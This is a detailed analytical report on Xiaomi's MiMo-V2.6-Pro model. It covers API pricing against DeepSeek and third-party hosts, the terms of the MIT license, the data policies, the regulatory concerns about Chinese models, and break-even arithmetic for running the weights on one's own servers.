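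Two models with different sizes and caches are very unlikely to cost exactly the same to serve. Lower costs may have allowed Xiaomi to cut its price, but it almost certainly based the size of the cut on DeepSeek's price list.

DeepSeek then abandoned those prices. On 13 August it announced higher rates for V4-Pro, with peak hours from 9 a.m. to noon and 2 p.m. to 6 p.m. Beijing time. Caixin's *Tech Brief (Aug. 14)* (2026) gives the peak rates, and DeepSeek (2026) set the off-peak rates at half of them. The last row applies each set of prices to the 50-call run with every possible cache hit:

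| Yuan per million tokens | Xiaomi since 27 May, and DeepSeek until August | DeepSeek off-peak | DeepSeek peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | ¥0.025 | ¥0.15 | ¥0.30 |
| Uncached input | ¥3 | ¥4.50 | ¥9 |
| Output | ¥6 | ¥13.50 | ¥27 |
| Total for the 50-call run | ¥0.91 | ¥2.10 | ¥4.21 |

Caixin's *DeepSeek Launches V4-Pro and Raises API Prices by as Much as 1,100%* (2026) called the increase a break from the long price war among Chinese AI developers. Rai (2026) pointed out in *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times* that the new rates were closer to those of DeepSeek's major rivals.

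DeepSeek's old prices may have been profitable, even though it later raised them. Its costs can hardly have quadrupled in three months, and it told customers that it wanted to "allocate resources more reasonably", which suggests that it had more demand than its chips could handle. A company that is short of capacity has good reason to raise even a profitable price.

DeepSeek's price increase still casts some doubt on a purely technical explanation of Xiaomi's price. Xiaomi's own comparison shows that DeepSeek-V4-Pro has an even smaller KV cache than V2.5-Pro, so if DeepSeek was losing money on long prompts at its old rates, Xiaomi probably was too.

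After August, Xiaomi could have doubled its prices and still charged less than DeepSeek's off-peak rate for the agent run. It kept them the same, which suggests it wanted more users, had spare capacity, or both. An idle chip costs nearly as much as a busy one, so selling unused capacity at a low price can make sense. The nighttime discount in Xiaomi's Token Plan fits the spare-capacity explanation.

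Not all Chinese developers charge this little. At Moonshot's rates for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the 50-call run would cost $1.74, about 13 times as much as on MiMo-V2.6-Pro. K3.1 Pro is a stronger model and may cost more to serve, but Moonshot also depends on selling its models, while Xiaomi also sells phones, appliances and cars.

### What other companies charge for the same weights

Third-party hosts offer a useful check on whether Xiaomi's price covers its costs, because they have to pay for chips but have no interest in promoting Xiaomi's products. If one of them can make money at Xiaomi's price, Xiaomi probably can too.

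Doubleword matched Xiaomi's price for V2.5-Pro, at $0.44 per million input tokens and $0.87 per million output tokens. GMI charged $0.35 for input, according to Artificial Analysis. DeepInfra charged $1 for input and $3 for output, and Novita AI charged $2 and $6 on 22 May, according to LLM Reference (2026), a directory of model providers.

Prices for V2.6-Pro varied even more. *PrimaLabs API Pricing* (2026), from ModelIndex.ai, showed the host PrimaLabs charging $4 for input on 5 November, while the cheapest host charged $0.348.

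These prices look scattered, but nearly all of them match a price that Xiaomi has charged or are a simple discount on one:

| Host | Model | Input / output price per million tokens | Closest Xiaomi price |
|---|---|---|---|
| GMI | V2.5-Pro | $0.35 / — | 20% below the price since May |
| Doubleword | V2.5-Pro | $0.44 / $0.87 | the price since May |
| Doubleword, batch | V2.5-Pro | $0.22 / $0.44 | the batch price |
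| DeepInfra | V2.5-Pro | $1 / $3 | the price before May |
| Novita AI | V2.5-Pro | $2 / $6 | the long-prompt price before May |
| Alibaba Cloud | V2.5-Pro | ¥7 / ¥21 | the price in China before May |
| Cheapest host in November | V2.6-Pro | $0.348 / — | 20% below the price since May |
| PrimaLabs | V2.6-Pro | $4 / $8 | 8% below UltraSpeed |

The hosts seem to have started from Xiaomi's price list rather than their own costs, so the expensive listings are poor evidence that Xiaomi sells below cost. Novita's listing predates the price cut, and DeepInfra and Alibaba Cloud may not have updated theirs. PrimaLabs probably charges more for speed. Its price for V2.6-Pro is close to UltraSpeed's, and ModelIndex.ai measured PrimaLabs at 298 tokens per second on Kimi K3.1 Pro.

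The cheap listings are better evidence, since a host that copies a price still has to serve customers at that price. Doubleword is mainly a batch service, so most of its sales of V2.5-Pro were presumably at its lower rates, perhaps at the batch price of $0.22 for input and $0.44 for output. It is unlikely to have chosen those rates if they were far below its costs. However, its real-time service had limited availability, and batch jobs are cheaper to run because the host can schedule them for idle chips. Doubleword's match is therefore weaker evidence of what it costs to answer customers immediately at any hour, as Xiaomi does.

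Flash provides better evidence. It has the same kind of attention design as Pro, and several hosts sell it at Xiaomi's price or below. *MiMo-V2.6-Flash API Pricing & Speed* gives these speeds for 4 December, all for 8-bit versions with the full context window:

| Host | Input / cached input / output price per million tokens | Output speed, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi | $0.14 / $0.003 / $0.28 | 29 |
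| DeepInfra | $0.14 / $0.003 / $0.28 | 123 |
| Cohere | $0.14 / $0.003 / $0.28 | 164 |
| Featherless | $0.063 / $0.013 / $0.20 | 563 |

Cohere and DeepInfra matched Xiaomi on all three prices, including the 98% cache discount, and generated text four to six times as fast. Their speed suggests that they run the model on their own servers rather than resell Xiaomi's service. High speed usually requires smaller batches, which raise the cost per token. If these companies can afford to run the model faster at the same prices, Xiaomi is probably not losing money on each token of its slower service.

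This evidence is also limited. A host may accept losses on a popular model to attract customers for its other services, and when demand is low, it can bear a price that would be ruinous at scale. The hosts also got the weights for free, so their prices can show that a company can cover the cost of running the model, but not that Xiaomi can recover the cost of creating it.

### What Xiaomi's accounts show

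Xiaomi's results for the third quarter of 2026 don't show whether the API makes a profit or a loss, because the company reports AI in the same segment as its electric cars. That segment had revenue of ¥23.9 billion in the quarter, most of it almost certainly from cars. *1072亿元，小米集团最新“成绩单”出炉！* (杨, 2026) reports that Xiaomi's president, Lu Weibing, said on 24 November that API use and AI-related revenue had continued to grow, but gave no figures.

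Xiaomi reported spending ¥27.4 billion on research and development in the first nine months of 2026, and more than 30% of that was related to AI, according to *小米Q3财报出炉* (杨, 2026). That comes to at least ¥8.2 billion, or about $1.2 billion, on AI.

Pro brings in about ¥1.2 per million tokens, assuming Artificial Analysis's mix of seven cached input tokens and two uncached ones for every output token. To cover the ¥8.2 billion spent on research over those nine months, Xiaomi would have had to sell about 25 trillion tokens a day, even if its servers had cost nothing. API sales are very unlikely to have been that high. But much of the research also serves Xiaomi's phones, cars and robots, so it would be unfair to charge all of it to the API.

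The reinforcement learning for V2.6-Pro was cheap by comparison. Xiaomi says it cost $2.6 million, about what customers would pay for 20 million of the 50-call runs.

Xiaomi has spent money to attract users. Before the May cut, it ran a creator incentive program named after 100 trillion tokens, and it described such programs as a first step toward large-scale use of MiMo. If it gave away that many tokens in the same mix, they would be worth about $18 million at Pro's current prices.

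Xiaomi also has reasons to keep developing the model even if the API earns little. Lu said that Xiaomi would keep increasing its investment in AI, chips and robots, even though high memory prices were squeezing profits, and would use the results in its phones, cars and home devices. If Xiaomi needs the model for those products anyway, any API revenue above the cost of the servers helps pay for its development.

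A loss on the API could easily be too small to matter to Xiaomi, even though the company is not in a strong position to waste money. Its net profit fell 68% in the third quarter, to ¥3.9 billion, mainly because of component costs and tougher competition, according to Yicai's *Xiaomi’s Third-Quarter Profit Plunges 68% as Memory Chip Costs Keep Rising* (2026). If Xiaomi sold a trillion tokens a day (an invented figure) and spent twice as much serving them as it earned, it would lose about ¥110 million a quarter, less than 3% of that reduced profit.

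Xiaomi has not published the figures needed to calculate its actual margin: what it pays for its servers, how busy they are, how long its customers' prompts are, and the cache hit rate across all customers. A server that is idle half the time costs roughly twice as much per token as one that is always busy, so Pro could lose money at today's price and become profitable just by attracting more users.

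## What does the MIT license permit, and what does it leave out?

The MIT license lets anyone run, change and sell Pro's weights without paying Xiaomi or asking its permission. The only condition is that copies include a short notice. The license also excludes claims against Xiaomi if the model is faulty or infringes someone else's rights. It doesn't cover Xiaomi's API, whose customers accept a separate service agreement and never receive the weights.

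### The license clause by clause

The license is about 170 words long and dates from the 1980s, when the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used it for ordinary software. It gives permission "to any person obtaining a copy of this software and associated documentation files". "Any person" includes companies, so Xiaomi's competitors can use the weights on the same terms as everyone else. Moonshot AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025), written for the model Kimi K2, reuses this wording and adds a condition.

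The word "software" in the license fits weights a little awkwardly, since weights are numbers that a program loads. Xiaomi's intention is clear enough, though, because when it released the V2.5 weights under the same license in April, it said that commercial use, further training and fine-tuning required no additional authorization.

The license lets a recipient use, copy, modify, merge, publish, distribute, sublicense and sell the software. For a language model, modifying includes quantization and fine-tuning (further training on new examples). Sublicensing lets a company pass the model on to its customers under its own contract, which can be stricter than Xiaomi's. The MIT license also lets a company keep its fine-tuned version secret, whereas some licenses, such as the GPL, require anyone who distributes a changed version to publish the changes.

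In return, the license requires the copyright notice and license text to accompany "all copies or substantial portions" of the software. In practice, anyone who passes the weights on has to leave the license file in the folder. This requirement doesn't affect someone who only runs the model privately.

The final part of the license excludes warranties and liability. If a company lets Pro manage a database and the model deletes it, the license gives the company no claim against Xiaomi for the loss. Some countries limit how far a supplier can exclude liability, particularly for deliberate harm or gross negligence, but someone who downloaded free weights would be unwise to rely on those limits.

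The license has no end date and no clause that lets Xiaomi cancel it. Lawyers have argued about whether the owner could still revoke a free license of this kind, but the risk looks small for anyone who keeps to the notice condition. A stricter license for MiMo-V3 would not change the terms of V2.6 copies already in circulation.

### Which weights Xiaomi released

Xiaomi MiMo listed three repositories (folders of model files) in its V2.6 collection at launch:

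| Repository | Listed size | License |
|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro-RL | 524 billion parameters | MIT |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash-RL | 159 billion parameters | very probably MIT |
| MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B | 9 billion parameters | unclear, may include Alibaba's terms |

The collection does not list a license. Artificial Analysis and Franzen both give Pro's license as MIT. The evidence for Flash is indirect. Xiaomi released MiMo-V2-Flash and both V2.5 models under the MIT license, and an exception for the smaller model in this release would be odd. However, each repository has its own terms, so a company that plans to build on one should read its license file and keep a copy with the download date.

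The 9-billion-parameter model needs more care because Xiaomi built it on Alibaba's Qwen. Alibaba has released many of its smaller Qwen models under the Apache 2.0 license, which is also permissive but has more conditions, such as requiring anyone who distributes changed files to mark them as changed. Xiaomi can put its own contribution under the MIT license, but it can't remove Alibaba's conditions from the parts that Alibaba made. Anyone redistributing this model should check for both sets of terms.

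The collection had no base model at launch. A base model has only been through pretraining, the first stage, in which it learns to predict text. Its developer has not yet trained it to follow instructions or act as an agent. Research labs often prefer a base model because they can shape its behavior without undoing someone else's training. The V2.5 release did include base weights under the MIT license, so a lab could start from those. It would then go without image and sound processing, which the V2.5 flagship lacked, and without everything Xiaomi added when training the newer model.

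### A fine-tuned version, a hosted copy and a model trained on the outputs

A software company that fine-tunes Pro on legal documents and sells access to the result doesn't have to pay Xiaomi. If customers reach the model only through the company's API, no copy leaves its servers, and the notice condition most likely doesn't apply. The company doesn't have to tell its customers that the product is based on MiMo. If it also installs the model on a law firm's own machines, it is distributing a copy and has to include Xiaomi's notice.

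Fine-tuning sometimes produces only a small add-on file, which the software combines with the original weights when it loads them. Whether such a file contains a "substantial portion" of the original is debatable, but including the notice takes almost no effort and avoids the question. The company also needs the right to use the legal documents, which Xiaomi's license can't give it.

A host that serves the model unchanged may charge whatever it likes and pays Xiaomi no royalty. The MIT license doesn't require hosts to disclose changes, so a host may also serve a more heavily quantized version without telling anyone. Customers who care about precision have to ask the host or test the model themselves. The license doesn't mention trademarks. A host can truthfully state that it runs MiMo-V2.6-Pro, but it shouldn't suggest that Xiaomi endorses its service.

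The third case is a lab that has Pro answer many questions and trains its own model on the answers, which is called distillation. Xiaomi presumably made its 9-billion-parameter model in a similar way, since the model has "Distill" in its name. If the lab runs the downloaded weights, the MIT license doesn't limit what it does with the answers. Ordinary answers are not copies of the weights, so the lab doesn't have to include the notice with its new model or give it the same license.

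If the lab instead buys the answers from Xiaomi's API, where a billion output tokens cost only $870, or $435 at the batch rate, it would have to follow the Xiaomi Service Agreement, which is posted on the API platform. AI companies often forbid customers to use outputs to develop competing models, so the lab should check the agreement for such a clause before it starts. It could not use the Token Plan in any case, because that plan bans automated scripts. If the lab used another company's API, that company's terms would apply. Running the weights itself is legally the simplest choice, although it requires [substantial hardware].

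### Patents, training data and copyright in the weights

The MIT license doesn't mention patents, but there is a good argument that it covers Xiaomi's own. A patent holder can forbid others to use or sell an invention, and the license expressly allows the recipient to use and sell the software. If Xiaomi sued a host for running Pro as published, the host could reply that Xiaomi had already given permission. The argument is weaker for a heavily modified version that relies on inventions the original didn't use.

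Apache 2.0 removes most of this doubt. Under it, contributors expressly license the patents that their contributions need, and anyone who sues over patents in the software loses that patent license. Neither MIT nor Apache 2.0 can grant rights to a third party's patents, which matters for Pro because it combines techniques from many laboratories. A company worried about patents would still have to do its own research.

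Training data is a larger gap. Xiaomi doesn't promise that it had the right to use all the text, images and recordings it trained Pro on, and the warranty exclusion specifically covers noninfringement. If a publisher finds that a company's MiMo-based product reproduces long passages from its books, it can sue the company, and the company can't use the license to recover its costs from Xiaomi. Several sellers of closed models promise to defend business customers against such claims, usually with conditions. Their higher prices partly pay for that promise, which could be worth more than the difference in token prices to a company that publishes large amounts of generated text.

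Copyright also may not protect weights at all. US copyright requires a human author, but training sets a model's weights automatically. Xiaomi's engineers chose the data, design and training method, but not the individual values of the model's trillion parameters. One could argue that their choices shaped the weights enough to count as authorship, and courts don't appear to have settled the question.

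Whether copyright protects the weights makes little difference to users of Pro. If it does, the MIT license gives them permission, and if it doesn't, they probably never needed it. The question matters much more to companies that attach restrictions to their models. Without copyright, they would have to rely on contract law and show that the person who downloaded the weights had agreed to the terms.

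### What Xiaomi does with API customers' data

Xiaomi (2026) promises customers who use the API inside China that it won't use their text for training or any other purpose without their prior consent. The promise, in a privacy policy in force since 25 June, mentions only text, although the same passage covers the collection of images, video and audio, all of which Pro accepts. A customer who wants to send confidential scans or recordings should ask Xiaomi whether the promise covers those files too.

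The policy sets no fixed retention period. Xiaomi keeps personal information as long as the stated purposes or the law require, then deletes or anonymizes it. Data in the KV cache can also stay on the server after the model answers, even if Xiaomi never trains on it. Xiaomi stores these customers' personal information in China.

Paying customers also have to verify their identity. Individuals do this with their full name and an identity document number. The policy lets Xiaomi collect and use personal information without consent for matters such as national security and criminal investigations. Companies elsewhere also have to comply with legal orders, but a foreign business may be less comfortable with Chinese authorities than with its own.

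A separate policy covers customers outside China. Franzen's warning about restrictions on Chinese servers implies that their requests may also go to China, but doesn't establish where Xiaomi processes them. The location may also vary by region. A company with strict data rules should have Xiaomi confirm the location in writing before sending sensitive data.

Xiaomi's desktop app has different data terms from its API in China. The app's July policy (Xiaomi, 2026) names data centers in the Netherlands and Singapore but also allows transfers to other countries. It lets Xiaomi train on users' prompts and the model's answers unless users opt out. The app also collects files, records of tool use and the model's reasoning. A programmer who assumes that the app follows the same rule as the API in China could therefore let Xiaomi train on a client's source code without realizing it.

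Anyone who runs the weights on their own machines avoids these policies altogether. With a third-party host, the host's policy applies instead.

### Stricter licenses: Kimi and MiniMax

Many open-weight models come with more conditions than the MIT license. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, quotes a condition that Moonshot AI added to the MIT license for Kimi K2 in July 2025. It required any commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue to display "Kimi K2" prominently on its interface. Very few companies are that large, and those that are could comply by adding a line of text.

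Moonshot adopted a much stricter license for Kimi K3 in July 2026. Willison notes in *7 posts tagged “janky-licenses”* that Moonshot no longer calls it a modified MIT license. According to Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope*, a company with revenue of more than $20 million a year needs a separate agreement with Moonshot to sell K3 as a cloud service. The K2 license used the same dollar figure, but for monthly revenue.

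A host with annual revenue of $30 million earns $2.5 million a month. The K2 license would let it sell the model without displaying the model's name, unless it had more than 100 million users, but the K3 license requires it to negotiate first. Interconnected calls the K3 threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it.

MiniMax, another Chinese developer, set stricter terms for M2.7. BestHub, a technology site, reports that the model's license is labeled MIT-style but allows free use only for non-commercial purposes such as research and personal experiments. Commercial users must get written permission in advance and display "Built with MiniMax M2.7". Commercial use under the license includes paid products and commercial API services.

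| Model | Main condition on commercial use |
|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | include the notice with copies |
| Kimi K2 | display the model's name in very large products |
| Kimi K3 | cloud hosts with revenue above $20 million a year need an agreement |
| MiniMax M2.7 | written permission, plus display of the model's name |

These differences also affect prices. Any host can offer Pro and undercut Xiaomi, so Xiaomi can't raise its price very far without losing customers. Moonshot has more control over the price of K3 because it can refuse an agreement to a large host or ask for a share of its revenue. If customers worry that Xiaomi might follow DeepSeek and raise its prices, the MIT license protects them better than a promise from Xiaomi would.

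### Open weights without open source

Xiaomi calls its models open source, as does much of the press. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a nonprofit that maintains the most widely accepted definition of open-source software, requires more than a permissive license for AI. Its Open Source AI Definition of October 2024 requires developers to release the weights, the code used to train and run the model, and a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. It doesn't require them to publish all the data.

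The MIT license is OSI-approved, so Pro's license terms don't prevent it from counting as open source. Kimi K3's and MiniMax M2.7's terms would, because the OSI doesn't accept licenses that discriminate between kinds of use. *A new kind of badgeware license?* (Maffulli, 2025) questioned even Kimi K2's milder condition on an OSI mailing list within days of that model's release. "Badgeware" is software whose license requires users to display the maker's name or logo.

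Pro more likely falls short on the training data. The European Open Source AI Index, which assesses developers' disclosure, found that Xiaomi had published both the base and the finished weights of MiMo-V2-Flash under an approved license, but no training code and no datasheet, a standard document that describes the data. Xiaomi has become more open since then. Franzen lists reinforcement-learning environments and training infrastructure as part of its open software, and the technical report for V2.6-Pro describes the reinforcement learning in some detail, including that each step used 1,568 prompts with 16 attempts at each. But to rebuild the model, an outsider would also need a similarly detailed account of the pretraining data, and there is no sign that Xiaomi has published one.

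Artificial Analysis also rates models on a 0-to-100 Openness Index. Pro's exact score is unclear, but a model with a permissive license and little information about its data would probably land in the middle, since models earn credit for transparency about data and methods as well as for access to the weights. The firm labels open-weight models "Commercial Use Restricted" if their licenses put conditions on commercial use. A plain MIT license gives the firm no reason to apply that label to Pro.

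The missing data matters little to a company that only wants to run or sell the model. It matters more to a hospital that has to explain how its software was developed, or to a researcher who wants to know whether Pro was trained on the test questions, because neither can get that information from the weights alone.

### Rules on Chinese models

A license from Xiaomi can't override a customer's rules. In longform.social's *Xiaomi releases MIT‑licensed MiMo models for long‑running AI agents* (2026), Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia warns that models of Chinese origin can raise concerns in regulated Western organizations. Those concerns may be about where the data goes or about the model itself. Running the weights on a server in Frankfurt solves the data problem, but it doesn't help if a bank's policy excludes Chinese models. The bank might worry that training has left biases or hidden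 behavior in the weights, which are hard to rule out by testing.

Governments can also restrict a model's use. Australia banned DeepSeek's products and services from government systems in February 2025, and Interconnected's headline on Kimi K3 mentions the risk of new US bans. A company that sells to public agencies should check their procurement rules before building a product on Pro, because replacing the model later could cost far more than the company saved on tokens.

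On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, some of them involving models and agents. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers. Xiaomi published V2.6-Pro's weights more than three weeks before the proposal, so they should be exempt. The draft also doesn't cover access through websites, apps and APIs, so foreign customers should be able to keep using Xiaomi's service.

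The weights of a future model such as MiMo-V3 would not be public yet, so Xiaomi might need an export license to release them if they involve a listed technology. The draft provides a simplified procedure for open-source exports, and the ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. The draft is therefore more likely to delay the release of V3's weights after the model appears on the API than to end Xiaomi's open releases.

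## When is it cheaper to run the weights oneself?

Running the weights oneself is seldom cheaper at Xiaomi's current prices. A rented eight-GPU server running agent tasks day and night would probably cost more than buying the same work from Xiaomi's API, and a server used only in office hours would cost several times as much. Most companies that run Pro themselves will do so for reasons other than price.

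### The 524-billion-parameter listing

At 8 bits each, 1.02 trillion parameters take up 1,020 gigabytes, and at 4 bits, 510. The files Xiaomi published for V2.6-Pro are probably somewhat larger than 510 gigabytes, since Xiaomi's 4-bit version of the previous model, *MiMo-V2.5-Pro-FP4-DFlash*, stores only the experts in 4 bits.

A rough count suggests that this format could explain the 524 billion parameters that Hugging Face lists for V2.6-Pro. In the V2.5-Pro dimensions published by Xiaomi MiMo, 69 layers have 384 experts each, and each expert consists of three tables of 6,144 by 2,048 numbers, which makes 1,000 billion parameters in total. Packed two to a byte, they would count as 500 billion, leaving 24 billion for everything else. The attention layers take up about 19 billion of that, and the remaining 5 billion is a plausible size for the vocabulary tables, draft layers, and image and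 audio components.

Packing is almost certainly the right explanation, because it also accounts for the listed size of the smaller model, V2.6-Flash. If V2.6-Flash has the same dimensions as its predecessor, V2.5, its experts hold 303 billion parameters and the rest of the model about 7 billion. Halving the first number and adding the second gives 159 billion, the figure listed in Xiaomi MiMo's collection. The same site lists Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.5-DFlash*, an 8-bit version of V2.5, at its full size of 311 billion.

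The sums above work only if Hugging Face leaves this format's scale factors out of its count. Every 32 parameters share one scale factor, which the software uses to convert the 4-bit values back to their proper range, so Pro would have about 31 billion of them.

The MiMo-V2.6-Pro download should be about 555 to 580 gigabytes. The experts take up about 500 gigabytes, the scale factors 31, and the other parameters between 24 and 48, depending on whether Xiaomi stores them in 8 or 16 bits. Kimi K2.6, a 4-bit model of about the same size, takes up 610 gigabytes according to Unsloth's *Kimi K2.6*, so the estimate is at least in the right range. Downloading 570 gigabytes over a one-gigabit connection takes about an hour and a quarter.

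### What fits on one server

A server also needs memory for the KV cache, which takes about 5 gigabytes for every 100,000 tokens of context. vLLM's recipe for V2.5-Pro lets the program use 95% of the memory on its eight H200 chips. The table applies that limit to three kinds of eight-GPU server and assumes 570 gigabytes for the 4-bit version:

| Eight GPUs | Total memory | Left for KV cache, 8-bit model | Left for KV cache, 4-bit experts |
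|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 640 GB | does not fit | 38 GB |
| H200 | 1,128 GB | 52 GB | 502 GB |
| B200 | 1,536 GB | 439 GB | 889 GB |

Eight H200s running the 8-bit model have room for about a million tokens, enough for one very long conversation or ten of 100,000 tokens each. With 4-bit experts, they have room for almost a hundred conversations of 100,000 tokens. These are upper limits, since the server also needs some memory for temporary results.

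SGLang's *MiMo-V2.5*, a setup guide for the previous models, more cautiously recommends one B200 server or two H200 servers for the 8-bit V2.5-Pro, and SGLang's developers have not yet verified the two-server setup. Xiaomi's sample command for the 4-bit version also spreads the model over 16 GPUs, with a context of only 65,536 tokens. By contrast, vLLM's *Kimi K2.6* lists eight H200s or about 640 gigabytes of total memory as the requirement for Kimi K2.6, and reports that four of Nvidia's newer B300 chips are enough.

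A company planning to run V2.6-Pro should therefore expect to need one H200 or B200 server, and perhaps a second if many people use long contexts. vLLM's *MiMo (Xiaomi)* lists a separate recipe for V2.6-Pro. There are also alternatives to Nvidia's chips. SGLang's guide has setups for V2.5-Pro on 16 or 64 of Google's TPU chips, depending on the generation, and Xiaomi named Amazon Web Services and Alibaba's chip company, T-Head, among the firms whose hardware supported that model on its release day.

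### The break-even rule

A server pays for itself when the work it finishes in an hour would have cost more on the API than the server costs for that hour:

jobs needed per hour = cost of the server per hour ÷ API price of one job

The 50-call agent run costs 13.2 cents on Xiaomi's API when every possible cache hit occurs. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, an eight-GPU server costs $24 an hour, so it has to finish 181 runs an hour to break even. To do that, it must process about 8,400 new input tokens and generate about 2,500 output tokens per second.

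Actual rental prices vary a lot. On 8 April 2026, the GPU rental company Spheron charged $23.23 an hour for eight H100s and $13.50 for three H200s. At that rate, eight H200s cost $36 an hour and have to finish 272 runs an hour to break even. Spheron's spot price, for machines it can take back at short notice, was $1.19 per H200, or $9.52 for eight, which lowers the requirement to 72 runs. These are one company's prices from eight months ago, so a calculation made now, in December, needs a new quote.

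### What one server can do

SGLang's guide reports measurements of V2.5-Pro on two eight-GPU servers with Nvidia Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100 and H200. Each server processed 30,800 new input tokens per second with 4,000-token prompts, 23,000 with 128,000-token prompts, and 7,300 with million-token prompts. When serving 64 customers at once, each server generated 1,875 output tokens per second. Multi-token prediction raised this to 3,873 when each pass through the model produced three tokens.

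At those speeds, the agent run's 167,000 new input tokens take about 8 seconds and its 50,000 output tokens about 13. A server working on dozens of runs at once could finish one about every 21 seconds, or 173 an hour, though each run would take much longer than 21 seconds from start to finish. That rate is just short of break-even at $24 an hour and well short at $36.

A poor cache hit rate raises the API bill, but it also gives a company's own server more to do. The table assumes the same hit rate in both places:

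| Share of input cached | API price of one run | Runs needed per hour at $24 | Runs needed per hour at $36 | Runs one server could finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every possible hit | $0.13 | 181 | 272 | 173 |
| 93% of all input | $0.20 | 119 | 179 | 125 |
| Half of the possible hits | $1.10 | 22 | 33 | 31 |
| None | $2.08 | 12 | 17 | 17 |

Self-hosting compares better with the API when little of the input is cached, because Xiaomi charges the most per hour of server time for uncached input. The tokens a server can prefill in an hour from 128,000-token prompts would cost $36 on the API, while those it can decode in an hour at 3,873 tokens per second would cost $12. A company that has Pro read large numbers of new documents and give one-word answers is therefore closest to saving money with its own server. But such work can usually wait, so it can be run at Xiaomi's batch rate, which lowers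 the price of the hour of prefill to $18.

The case for self-hosting is strongest when a company's server can keep cached results longer than Xiaomi does. If an agent's users return to the same long documents every few hours, Xiaomi may have deleted the cached results each time, while a company can reserve its own memory and drives for them. If the API delivered half of the possible cache hits and the company's server delivered all of them, a server at $36 an hour would need 33 runs an hour to break even and could finish 173.

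The figure of 173 is a rough estimate. The decode test used prompts of 16,000 tokens, but the agent's prompts average 93,500, so the server reads a larger KV cache for every token. A company that copies SGLang's setup also has to rent two servers and find twice as much work for them. On the other hand, the tests date from V2.5-Pro's release in April, and serving software tends to get faster. V2.6-Pro also has a better draft model. With a similar draft model, Xiaomi's 4-bit V2.5-Pro produced 4.3 tokens per pass on a programming test and 6.3 in web development. If the better draft model doubled the decode speed, the server could finish about 250 runs an hour, enough at $24 but still not at $36.

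A second benchmark in SGLang's guide looks worse for self-hosting. Eight B200s serving up to 100 short requests at a time processed 2,679 input tokens and generated 1,736 output tokens per second. An hour of that work would cost $9.63 on Xiaomi's API, while renting eight B200s for an hour costs $16.48 even at Spheron's spot price. The test used random text and no multi-token prediction, so real work would go faster, though perhaps not enough to make self-hosting cheaper.

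Until May, at V2.5-Pro's original prices, the agent run cost $1.22 through the API even with every possible cache hit, so a server costing $36 an hour needed only 30 runs an hour to break even. If it could finish 173, self-hosting cost about a sixth as much as the API. Xiaomi's price cut removed that advantage, and another price change could bring it back.

### Idle hours, staff and buying the server

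These figures all assume that the server is busy around the clock. At $36 an hour, a month costs about $26,300. If the company uses the server for only eight hours on 22 working days, each busy hour costs $149 and the server has to complete 1,128 runs in that hour. It would take about 450 developers, each starting 20 runs a day, to generate that many runs, and one server could handle less than a sixth of them. Adding customers doesn't help, because the company then needs more servers. Renting by the hour and shutting down at night helps a great deal, if machines are available again in the morning.

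Someone also has to install updates, watch for failures and diagnose slowdowns. Half the time of an engineer who costs $200,000 a year adds $11.40 to every hour of the year, which takes 86 more agent runs per hour to offset. For a single server, this can easily determine whether running the weights oneself is cheaper.

Buying is cheaper than renting if the server stays busy for years. A server that cost $400,000, lasted four years, and used $2 of electricity and space per hour would cost $13.40 an hour in total. It would have to finish 101 runs an hour to break even, so at 173 runs an hour it would need to be busy 59% of the time, including nights and weekends. Adding half an engineer's time would raise the break-even point to 188 runs an hour, more than the server can do. A company with ten such servers and two engineers would break even at about 79% use. All of these inputs are assumptions,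 and the scarcity of memory chips may well have made servers more expensive.

The buyer also risks another fall in prices. If a company bought a server in April to avoid paying $1.22 per run, the price it was avoiding would have dropped to 13 cents by June. However, a company that already owns suitable servers for another purpose and leaves them idle at night would pay little more than the electricity to run Pro overnight, which could be cheaper than any API.

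### Reasons to self-host at a loss

**Data that may not leave the company** is probably the most common reason to run the weights oneself. Franzen mentions restrictions on Chinese servers, but some organizations go further and forbid any outside processing. A defense contractor or a hospital may need a machine in its own building, with no internet connection. Rented GPUs don't meet that requirement because the data is still on another company's hardware.

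If the load is light, Flash may be good enough. Its files should come to about 170 gigabytes by the same arithmetic as for Pro, so it could run on two H200s, which would cost $9 an hour in total at Spheron's April price.

Fine-tuning is another reason to run the weights oneself, because Xiaomi's price list covers only its own models. Training all of Pro's parameters takes far more hardware than serving them. Common training methods need about 16 bytes per parameter, or 16 terabytes for the whole model, which would fill about 15 H200 servers. Most companies would instead train a small add-on file. The 4-bit release complicates this a little because the software may first have to convert the experts to a more precise format, which doesn't restore the detail lost in rounding.

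Some users also need a version that nobody can withdraw, as Xiaomi did with V2.5-Pro on its API in October. A forced change of model is a nuisance for a chatbot, but it could mean starting again for a company that has spent six months validating a medical product with one model. Researchers who want others to be able to repeat their experiments have the same problem. These users can keep a copy of the weights and rent GPUs when they need the old version, rather than run a server all year.

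A company's own server also has guaranteed capacity, and it can be faster. In SGLang's tests, a single user on eight B200s received 101 tokens per second without multi-token prediction, about twice the 51.3 that Artificial Analysis measured for V2.6-Pro at launch. With 64 users per Hopper server and multi-token prediction, each received about 60. But the company is limited to the capacity it owns. If twice as many employees as usual start agents at the same time, they have to wait, and if the only server fails, they have no model. A company that can't accept this needs a second server, which doubles the cost.

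### Third-party hosts and reserved servers

A third-party host often solves the data-location problem without charging for idle hours, because many customers share its machines and pay per token. A host with prices close to Xiaomi's, such as Doubleword, is almost always cheaper than renting GPUs to run the model privately.

Hosts also drop models. By December, Artificial Analysis listed only one host for V2.5-Pro. A customer who depends on a particular version needs a contract that specifies how long the host will keep it.

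In a reserved deployment, the host runs the model on GPUs set aside for one customer and charges by the hour. The break-even rule is the same as for renting, with the host's margin added, so a reserved deployment rarely costs less than Xiaomi's API. But the customer gets a fixed version and predictable capacity, can usually install a fine-tuned model, and doesn't have to hire anyone to look after the machines. For a company that would need only one or two servers, it is probably better value than running the model in-house.

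At the table's assumed rate of 173 fully cached runs an hour per server, self-hosting saves money only if the server is always busy and costs less than about $23 an hour, including staff.

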